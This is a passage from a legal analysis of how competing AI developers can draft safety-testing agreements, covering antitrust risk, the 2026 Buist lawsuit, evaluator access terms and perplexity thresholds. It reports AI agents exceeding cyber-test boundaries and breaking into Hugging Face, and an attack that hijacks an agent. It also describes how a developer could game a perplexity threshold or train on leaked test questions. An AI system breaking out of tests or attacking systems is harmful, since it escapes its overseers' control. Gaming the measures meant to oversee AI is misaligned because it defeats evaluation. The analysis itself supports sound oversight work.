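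Even under the rule of reason, developers would have to be careful about how they used safety to justify an agreement. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price for a client's work, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence because defendants may argue that a restriction improves competition, but not that competition itself is harmful.

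That is a problem for A, B and C, because their best reason for waiting is to protect people who may never buy an AI product, such as patients in a hospital that someone attacks with a model's help. A judge assessing effects on competition may give that protection little or no weight. The developers would also need to show a benefit to buyers, for instance that independent tests let customers compare models they couldn't check themselves. They could also cite *United States v Brown University* (1993), though it does not bind courts in California. In that case, a federal appeals court told a trial judge to consider whether an agreement among universities to award aid only for financial need had widened access to education.

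### Sorting the clauses by risk

The table lists the clauses that safety agreements tend to contain, roughly from least to most risky under competition law. The assessments are for US law, and the facts of a particular agreement could change any of them.

| Clause | Likely treatment | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing data on incidents | Rule of reason; low risk | Adding prices, launch dates or research plans |
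| Common test methods | Rule of reason; low risk if the process is open | Letting companies with a commercial interest control the vote |
| Mutual access to models | Rule of reason; moderate risk | Access before release, which shows a rival what is coming |
| Withholding release | Unsettled; possibly illegal per se | A delay longer than the tests need, or one company's failure holding back another |
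| Capping capability | High risk, as a direct limit on output and quality | No link to a particular danger |
| Boycotting non-members | High risk, sometimes illegal per se | Control over something that outsiders need in order to compete |

The Justice Department and the FTC offered some reassurance about sharing incident data in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threats should not raise antitrust concerns. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, several experts cite that position in response to AI developers who say they need special permission. It applies well enough to a jailbreak or a stolen password, but less clearly to news that a rival's unreleased model has acquired a new ability, because that news is also commercial intelligence.

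Whether common test methods comply with competition law can depend on who writes them. In *Allied Tube v Indian Head* (1988), a private association was deciding whether its electrical code should approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited about 230 new members to attend the annual meeting and vote against it, and the proposal failed by four votes. The Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, could be liable, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law. The Court also accepted that private safety standards can help competition if experts set them on their merits, under procedures that keep commercial interests from biasing the result. A test committee made up only of A, B and C's employees would have difficulty showing that it met these conditions.

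According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's briefing, OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models for weaknesses, with each side guaranteeing not to keep the other's data. Because any customer can already use those models, neither company would learn much about the other's plans. But tests limited to public models are also less useful for safety, and Felstead regards that limit as a shortcoming of the two companies' first joint evaluation, in 2025. Musk has proposed that rivals test one another's models before release. An outside evaluator could test unreleased models without revealing them to competitors.

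For withholding release, Felstead assesses four designs that Alaga and Schuett had proposed in 2023 for pausing work on dangerous models:

- If each developer decides alone to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If developers contract with one another to pause, the risk is considerable, because a court may see a plain restriction of output.
- If each contracts separately with the same auditor, and one developer's failed test also pauses the others, the effect may be much the same. An independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason.
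- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not break antitrust law.

A court could still find an agreement among the developers even if each has a separate contract with the same auditor. American appeals courts have recently differed over companies that feed data to a shared supplier, as Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) explains. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a claim against Atlantic City casinos that used the same pricing software, partly because each allegedly knew that its competitors were also supplying private data. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas, although the allegations were not identical. An evaluator that works for all three developers should therefore never pass one developer's launch dates to another.

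The case on boycotts is *Fashion Originators' Guild v FTC* (1941), which involved a guild much like the Council that A, B and C might set up. Dress designers, angry about cheap copies, had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked them. Their guild inspected shops, ran its own tribunals and fined members who broke the rules. The Supreme Court upheld an order to stop, and objected that the guild was acting as a private government with its own courts. It made no difference that the designers thought copying was wrong. Later decisions are more lenient towards groups that do not control something their rivals need, but frontier developers and their investors control much of the world's computing power. If A, B and C persuaded cloud companies to refuse service to D until it joined, D would have a strong claim.

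### Smog devices and diesel tanks

The two closest precedents both concern carmakers that cooperated on technology for cleaner exhausts.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to share patents on smog-control devices royalty-free, which looked public-spirited. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the devices and to install them only on agreed dates, so that no company would get ahead. The carmakers denied wrongdoing and settled that autumn by accepting a court order barring such agreements. No judge ruled on whether the original arrangement was illegal.

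In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had broken Article 101 between 2009 and 2014. At meetings, their engineers had agreed on the size of tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, and on how far a car should travel between refills. The companies could have cleaned exhaust better than the law required, but the agreement removed the pressure to compete on doing so. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

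This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 per cent because the question was new, a discount later defendants couldn't expect. It also told the companies which forms of cooperation it did not object to, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks.

AI developers can point out that A, B and C would hold back technology that might harm the public, whereas the carmakers held back technology that protected it. That difference should count for a good deal under Article 101(3), and perhaps with an American prosecutor deciding whether to bring a case. It does not take their agreement outside Article 101(1), which covers limits on technical development whatever the technology does. The European case also suggests that the agreement should set a minimum that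 every company is free to exceed. A promise to test for at least 30 days leaves B free to test for 60 and advertise it. If the three also agreed that nobody would test for longer or claim to be safer than the others, they would be repeating what the carmakers did.

### The suit of 18 September 2026

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) gives the fullest account of the case, *Buist v Anthropic*. The plaintiffs make a single claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They seek three times their losses, which US antitrust law allows, and an order ending the alleged agreement.

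These plaintiffs rely mainly on what the companies' leaders posted in public, whereas price-fixing cases usually depend on secret meetings. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for industry-wide coordination and limits on the rate of progress. According to the complaint, Musk replied "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. The plaintiffs also say that company representatives had been meeting since July, when executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

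The subscribers object to the companies slowing development together. They accept that a company may slow down by itself for safety reasons (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026) and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). In words close to the *Professional Engineers* ruling, they say that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

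Anyone bringing a competition claim will first have to prove an agreement. Saying "I agree" about an essay can mean simply sharing its opinion, as in Altman's post. As ETV Bharat reproduces it, he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" but promised only to let in embedded evaluators, which a company can do without delaying any release. The July statement also asked governments to act, and companies are generally free to lobby together.

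Judges sometimes infer an agreement from public statements, but usually because matching conduct followed. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) describes an Illinois case in which manufacturers allegedly announced and then made price increases in close succession at least seven times. In November, a judge in the same district as *Buist* allowed a claim to proceed that three makers of memory chips had cut supply together. The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026) quotes her comparison of the companies to "hawks flying in formation". The AI subscribers have stated their approval unusually openly, but so far there is little sign of four companies slowing down together.

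Their theory of loss is harder still to prove. Subscription prices did not rise, but the plaintiffs say they pay partly for continuing improvements, so if the companies agree to improve more slowly, the same monthly fee buys less. Levine notes that they concede the effect has not yet appeared in any product. They will eventually need evidence of what they would have received without the agreement. Legal 500 reports that another federal judge, Rita Lin, recently dismissed a claim that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would have existed without those deals. A court order against future coordination may be a more realistic aim for the subscribers than damages.

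No reported ruling had addressed any of these questions by mid-November. SpaceXAI tried to split its part of the case from the rest and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to separate the company from the case, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. No court has certified a class, and the first case conference was due on 23 December.

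Developers also face the opposite complaint. In November, four non-profit organisations asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the non-profits won, all five companies would have to stop, whether or not they had agreed to.

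### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem and, in his essay, asked the US government to mediate between developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin giving the public more confidence. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also thought the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety.

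The two positions are closer than they sound, because they concern different activities. Altman and Lehane are probably right about conversations on safety, shared incident data and outside evaluators. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that developers already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. But Amodei's essay went beyond conversations to limits on the pace of progress, where the companies would be taking a serious risk. The request also seems to have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

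FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected on 15 September. He stressed that he was giving a personal opinion, and said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulation would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let the incumbents stop competing. A month earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as evidence. Amodei regards that pace as the danger, so the two men disagree about whether competition in this market should be fully protected. Ferguson's suspicion is well founded for a general licence to coordinate, but it has much less force against a waiver limited to sharing test results, which would do little to keep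 newcomers out.

Informal government approval would not protect the companies in any case. In *United States v Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies bought surplus petrol to support prices and argued that federal officials knew and approved. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence, because Congress had provided a specific way to get approval and the companies hadn't used it. By the same reasoning, President Trump's signature on the Accord gives the other signatories no immunity.

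### The lawful routes and what each protects

Several existing procedures reduce the risk without a new waiver, though most leave a large gap.

| Route | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter from the Justice Department | States whether the Department currently intends to challenge a plan | Suits by customers, states and the FTC; the Department can change its mind |
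| Notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Limits damages to actual losses instead of three times the loss; the Act also guarantees the rule of reason | Liability itself; agreements that restrict the marketing of products |
| Voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A defence to civil and criminal antitrust claims for actions within the agreement | Anything outside the agreement or not done in good faith |
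| Petitioning government | Joint requests for new rules | Any joint slowdown while the companies wait for an answer |
| EU guidance on horizontal agreements | Shows how the Commission will assess cooperation between competitors | National courts and the European Court of Justice are not bound by it |

A business review letter suits the sharing of incident data. The companies describe their plan in full before they start, and the Department publishes its answer. In 2014 it told the security firm CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a platform on which companies would exchange information about cyberattacks. A letter would not have stopped the *Buist* plaintiffs from suing, although a judge might find it persuasive.

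The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is better for joint work on test methods. The companies must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their written agreement. The Act also covers organisations that develop standards through an open and balanced process, but not the companies that take part in that process. It excludes most agreements that restrict how members market their own products, so A, B and C could use it for a shared testing laboratory but probably not for their promise to delay a release.

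Section 708 gives the strongest protection, but that protection is the hardest to obtain. The government has to sponsor the agreement for purposes of national defence, which the statute defines broadly, and the attorney general has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep records. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. Section 708 could cover an agreement to delay a model's release, but the administration, which has accused the developers of trying to shield themselves from competition, would have to sponsor it.

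Companies may petition the government together even if the law they want would hurt their competitors, a rule dating from *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v Noerr* (1961). But they may not use a boycott to pressure it. In *FTC v Superior Court Trial Lawyers* (1990), lawyers in Washington refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal per se, although they were free to lobby for higher fees. If A, B and C announced that they would release no new models until Congress passed a safety law, they would be in a similar position to the lawyers.

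American companies also lack general guidance on cooperating with competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024 without replacing them. Felstead's proposed reforms include new guidance. Anyone drafting an agreement should check whether the agencies have since issued any.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines are more helpful. They favour standards that anyone can help write, that companies are free to ignore or exceed, and that outsiders can use on fair terms. Their chapter on sustainability also counts benefits to society at large if the consumers harmed by a restriction are among those who gain. That chapter was written with pollution and working conditions in mind, but developers could argue by analogy that users of AI models are among the people a dangerous model would threaten. The Commission can also issue an informal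 guidance letter on a new question.

### Classifying what A, B and C agreed

The promise to give the evaluator access carries little risk, because access alone does not delay a release. The 30-day period attached to it carries more risk, because it imposes the same minimum delay on three competitors. A court would probably apply the rule of reason if the tests take about 30 days and the developers can show why. An email saying that 30 days "stops anyone jumping ahead" would seriously hurt their case.

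The promise to withhold a dangerous model is riskier, though two limits reduce the risk. The promise applies only when an outsider finds a danger on an agreed list, and a failed test stops only the company whose model failed. A and C can keep selling while B repairs its model, so customers still have a choice. But competitors are still promising each other not to sell, and no American court has decided whether the rule of reason applies to a safety agreement of this kind. The developers should therefore ask for a business review letter before they sign.

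If the three later created the Council, its inspections and its power to suspend a release would need the same link to specific tests. A power over members who have agreed to it is easier to defend than the guild's campaign against shops, as long as the Council takes no action against D and lets D join on the same terms. Even routine notices could raise competition concerns, because if A learns that the evaluator has started work on B's model, A also learns that B is likely to launch in about a month.

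An email in which B agreed to sign only if the others did would help A and C prove their contract, but it would make the antitrust problem worse. A customer suing all three would put it in front of the judge as proof that they had agreed to restrict competition. The developers cannot avoid this by keeping the exchange vague, which would only cost them the contract. They can narrow what they exchange and say so in the text:

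> 6. The periods in this agreement are minimum periods for safety testing, and any Party may test for longer. Nothing in this agreement limits what a Party may research, train or charge. A failed test restricts only the Party whose model failed it.
>
> 7. The Evaluator and the Council shall not tell one Party about another Party's prices, release dates or development plans. If a court or an arbitrator finds any clause unlawful, the other clauses remain in force.

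Under clause 7, B would still owe the evaluator the missing 21 days of access even if B persuaded a court to strike out the promise about release.

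## Writing evaluation and access duties so that a breach can be proved

B owes the evaluator 21 more days of access, but A has to prove it. A claimant in a civil case must show that its account is more likely than not to be true, and B and the evaluator hold the records of who used the model and when. B could also argue that "30 days' access" includes the three weeks the evaluator had already spent with an unfinished version, which brings the total to 30.

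That argument is plausible because developers do give testers unfinished versions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) as well as the final launch candidates. A checkpoint can lack abilities that the finished model has. If the agreement doesn't say which version starts the clock, A could lose.

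### Eight terms to settle

The table contrasts vague wording with wording that a judge could apply by checking a document or log. The last column gives the main drawback for confidentiality or security.

| Term | Vague wording | Provable wording | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model | "Our most advanced models" | The version the company intends to release, identified by a digital fingerprint of its file | The evaluator learns about unreleased products |
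| Trigger | "Before major releases" | Before anyone outside the company, or more than 50 employees, can use the model | Reveals launch plans and internal use |
| Start and length | "Timely access" | 30 full days from the evaluator's written confirmation that access works | More time in which someone could steal or leak the model |
| Depth | "Appropriate access" | A schedule listing the interface, safeguards to switch off, training logs, weights (if any) and staff | Exposes trade secrets; copied weights are gone for good |
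| Payment | "We will support independent testing" | A fixed fee, paid before testing starts | Small, though the fee hints at the scale of testing |
| Publication | "We will share findings as appropriate" | The evaluator may publish after 30 days; the developer may remove only listed kinds of information | Could expose a weakness before the developer fixes it |
| Reporting | "We will raise serious concerns" | The evaluator tells a named board committee and a named official within 24 hours | A leaked warning could help an attacker |
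| Adverse finding | "We will take findings into account" | No release until the evaluator certifies that it found no listed danger | A delayed launch may tell rivals that the model failed |

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous behaviour, has already used terms close to some of these. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to the most capable internal models they had during a fixed window, from 16 February to 16 March. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the report but had no editorial control. METR also stated that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

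Giving outside evaluators access to models creates security risks. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests at two outside partners. Such tests sometimes run with safeguards lowered, to measure what a model could do without them. Attackers also target evaluators. METR reports in its *Updates* that attackers stole a key to public models from it and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An access schedule should therefore set security standards for the evaluator too.

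Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer like B that sees them in advance can train the model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for a situation in which each side needs information that the other wants to withhold. The agreement should specify whose computers will run the tests and who can read the questions.

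The last row of the table would change the hypothetical case most. The release promise allows B to launch while the evaluator is still examining the model. If B needed a certificate to release the model, its release on the ninth day would break both promises.

A certificate also covers the case where an evaluator has found no danger but is not satisfied. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI systems automating AI research. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey about how people used the models, but it did not find that the models were dangerous. Under A, B and C's wording, a result like that would not stop a release. But if a release depends on a certificate, a slow evaluator could hold it up, so the evaluator also needs a deadline.

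### What government testers received

In 2024, OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, early access to its next frontier model, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the results of the company's voluntary agreements with CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

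CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version to look for weaknesses. It found two vulnerabilities but at first thought nobody could exploit them. After more analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI would have missed the danger if it had stopped after its initial analysis, which is a good argument for a minimum testing period.

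According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave the British institute internal policies and versions of models with some protections removed. The two organisations met weekly, and the institute produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

These accounts give a drafter a useful list of items for an access schedule, but they describe what OpenAI provided, not what it was required to provide. It is also unclear what CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI require. *The Voluntary AI Safety Era Is Ending* (2026), a trade blog post by Tech Jacks Solutions, notes that press reports called the agreements "formal" without establishing whether they had legal force.

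### Laboratories that test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of OpenAI's findings, dated 27 August 2025. OpenAI tested whether two Claude models followed the right instructions, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts and schemed against their users. In the tests for made-up facts, the Claude models often declined to answer when they were unsure. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse.

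The exchange is a poor template for a 30-day clause because the models were already on sale, so neither company could break a promise by releasing early. The agreement the two companies are reportedly negotiating has the same limitation.

Musk's proposal for cross-testing before release would create a duty that a company could breach. Rivals have the skill to find serious faults and a strong motive to look for them, but also a motive to exaggerate what they find. A and C could use their skill to supply test questions to the evaluator, which would run them on B's model and withhold the detailed results from A and C.

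### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that those at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". That phrase is hard to enforce because employees' access varies with their jobs, and a receptionist's differs from a research director's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a better standard that METR suggested in October, under which evaluators would ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". It is better because a judge could compare the evaluators' permissions with those of such an employee.

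Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* report its terms. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's terms are the fullest, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them at length. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds the restrictions on talking to staff.

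| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| People and length | Six METR employees; no end date reported | A team of six for four months |
| Systems | Company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
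| Publication | No veto; METR may publicly dispute redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR has much broader access than Apollo, but a breach of Apollo's terms would be easier to prove in some respects. "Four months" and a list of approved staff are specific, whereas the parties could dispute what "roughly comparable" means. A drafter should combine access as broad as METR's with terms as precise as Apollo's.

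The two reports on Anthropic also differ on a point that the contract would need to settle. Reuters reports that METR may not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News reports that Anthropic may ask METR to remove these three kinds of information from a publication. An evaluator that has seen the architecture can at least judge whether it matters to the risk.

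OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

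OpenAI presents the assessments as supporting its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They may well satisfy the Accord, which calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator. But the reported terms don't require OpenAI to delay any release until an evaluator has reached its conclusions, so OpenAI could launch a model before the reports came out and still honour all four agreements.

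Who should pay evaluators is also unsettled. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic funds the work of its other embedded evaluator, a unit of the consultancy Accenture, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes, and a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its inquiry into the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

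Paying a fixed fee in advance stops a developer from withholding money over a bad report, but the evaluator may still feel pressure to please the developer to win the next contract. A and C could reduce that pressure by paying into a common fund with B and agreeing that B alone can't drop the evaluator.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

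Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but had not said what he had done wrong. His post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and called the stated grounds a pretext. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns.

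OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also alleged a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still committed to embedding outside assessors. The Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

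Neither account quotes the messages, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A contract that listed what staff could tell METR, and through which channel, could have made the dispute much easier to resolve. OpenAI could have pointed to a message that broke the rules, or Korbak could have shown that his messages complied.

Statutes leave a gap here. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects an employee who confidentially reveals a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, but a private evaluator is neither. A, B and C could add:

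> 8. Employees may privately answer the Evaluator's questions about a covered model through the channel in Schedule 5. A Party shall not dismiss or penalise an employee for doing so, or treat the answer as a breach of confidence. The employee may enforce this clause.

The drawback is that an employee could pass on a trade secret the evaluator didn't need, but the evaluator's own duty of confidentiality should cover that risk. Apollo's terms give OpenAI more protection. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A developer should not be able to block publication of a plain fact, such as the date access ended, by refusing to confirm it.

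### Perplexity as a trigger

A must also show that B's model was above the agreed threshold, and developers might use perplexity as a common measure for this. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity and agree not to go past certain limits until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

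A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. To score it, testers run it on text that it did not see in training and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

Perplexity is the number *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower scores on either measure mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

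Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. He writes that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman backed the measure, alongside other evaluations, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed requiring developers to show, before crossing the first threshold, that they can monitor their models. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested a related idea, a collective limit on how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. Neither proposal is a contract, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

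Perplexity is useful as a contractual trigger because a developer can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. Its greatest weakness is that it mostly reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving the score. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they came out almost three years apart. A threshold set a little below GPT-4's score could therefore have missed GPT-5.2.

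Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* explains that a fair comparison needs the same text divided into tokens in the same way. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because the company measured its models on its own internal code.

Companies usually cheat on a benchmark to get a better result. Here B would want a worse one, to stay on the permitted side of the line, and it would have several ways to get it:

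- B could use longer tokens. If a text has 1,000 tokens and the model scores 0.70, the total is 700. Divide the same text into 800 tokens with the same total, and the score rises to 0.875 although the model predicts the text equally well.
- B could distort the probabilities the model reports while leaving their order unchanged. Its first choice for each token would be the same, but its score would be worse.
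- B could stop pretraining just short of the threshold and spend the rest of its computing power on reinforcement learning.

Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens deals with the first trick. To prevent the second, the evaluator itself would need to run the original model on private text that B has never seen. Only a further trigger, such as a test of dangerous abilities, would catch the third.

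Perplexity could therefore be one of several triggers for testing, but A, B and C shouldn't rely on it alone. Using it as a ceiling on development would be worse, because they would be agreeing to limit the quality of their products, which would create competition problems.

### Proving the nine days

Suppose B opened access on 1 June and released the model on 10 June. A can easily prove the release date from B's announcement. If B told the evaluator in writing that it was opening access under the agreement, that message is good evidence that B considered the model above the threshold. A still has to prove when access began, when it ended, and that the evaluator had the right version.

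The best evidence is a log that B's system creates automatically and the evaluator's own record. US federal courts accept routine business records as evidence if they meet certain conditions, and a qualified person's written certificate can often replace live testimony. A has neither record, but in a lawsuit it could demand B's log and subpoena the evaluator's. This can be harder in arbitration, because the federal appeals court that covers California held in *CVS Health v Vividus* (2017) that the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't let arbitrators order outsiders to hand over documents before a hearing. That is another reason for the evaluator to sign the agreement.

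The word "day" needs a definition too. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in total, Mother Jones reports, and B might count a day in its offices differently from a day of remote access. The parties could write:

> 9. The 30 days begin when the Evaluator confirms in writing that it can use everything in Schedule 6 with the version the Party intends to release. A calendar day counts only if this access works for at least 20 hours.
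>
> 10. The Party shall log the Evaluator's access, send the Evaluator a copy every day, and keep the log for five years. A day missing from the log does not count unless the Party proves that access worked.
>
> 11. The Party shall not release the model until the Evaluator has certified that it had 30 days of access and found none of the dangers on the agreed list. The Evaluator shall issue or refuse the certificate within five days of the thirtieth day. If it does neither, the Party may release the model.
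>
> 12. Once a model is on the market, the Evaluator shall tell any Party that asks when access began and ended and which version it tested. No duty of confidentiality prevents this.

Clause 10 shifts the burden of proof to B for any gap in B's records. Five years is long enough because California normally gives a claimant four years to sue on a written contract. Clause 12 applies only after release, so A can't use it to learn B's launch plans.

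The version needs a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. A late safety fix would produce a new fingerprint and restart the 30 days, so the parties could let the evaluator approve small changes without a restart. If B keeps the model on its own servers, outsiders can't compute the fingerprint, so the Council's inspectors would have to check it there.

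A would then need the evaluator's confirmation of 1 June, the log up to the cut-off, and B's announcement of 10 June. The evaluator's three weeks with an unfinished version would not count. If the fingerprints showed that B had released a different version from the one it sent for testing, and the evaluator had not approved the change, B would be even worse off, because it would have given no days of access to the model it released.

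## Choosing remedies and exit terms

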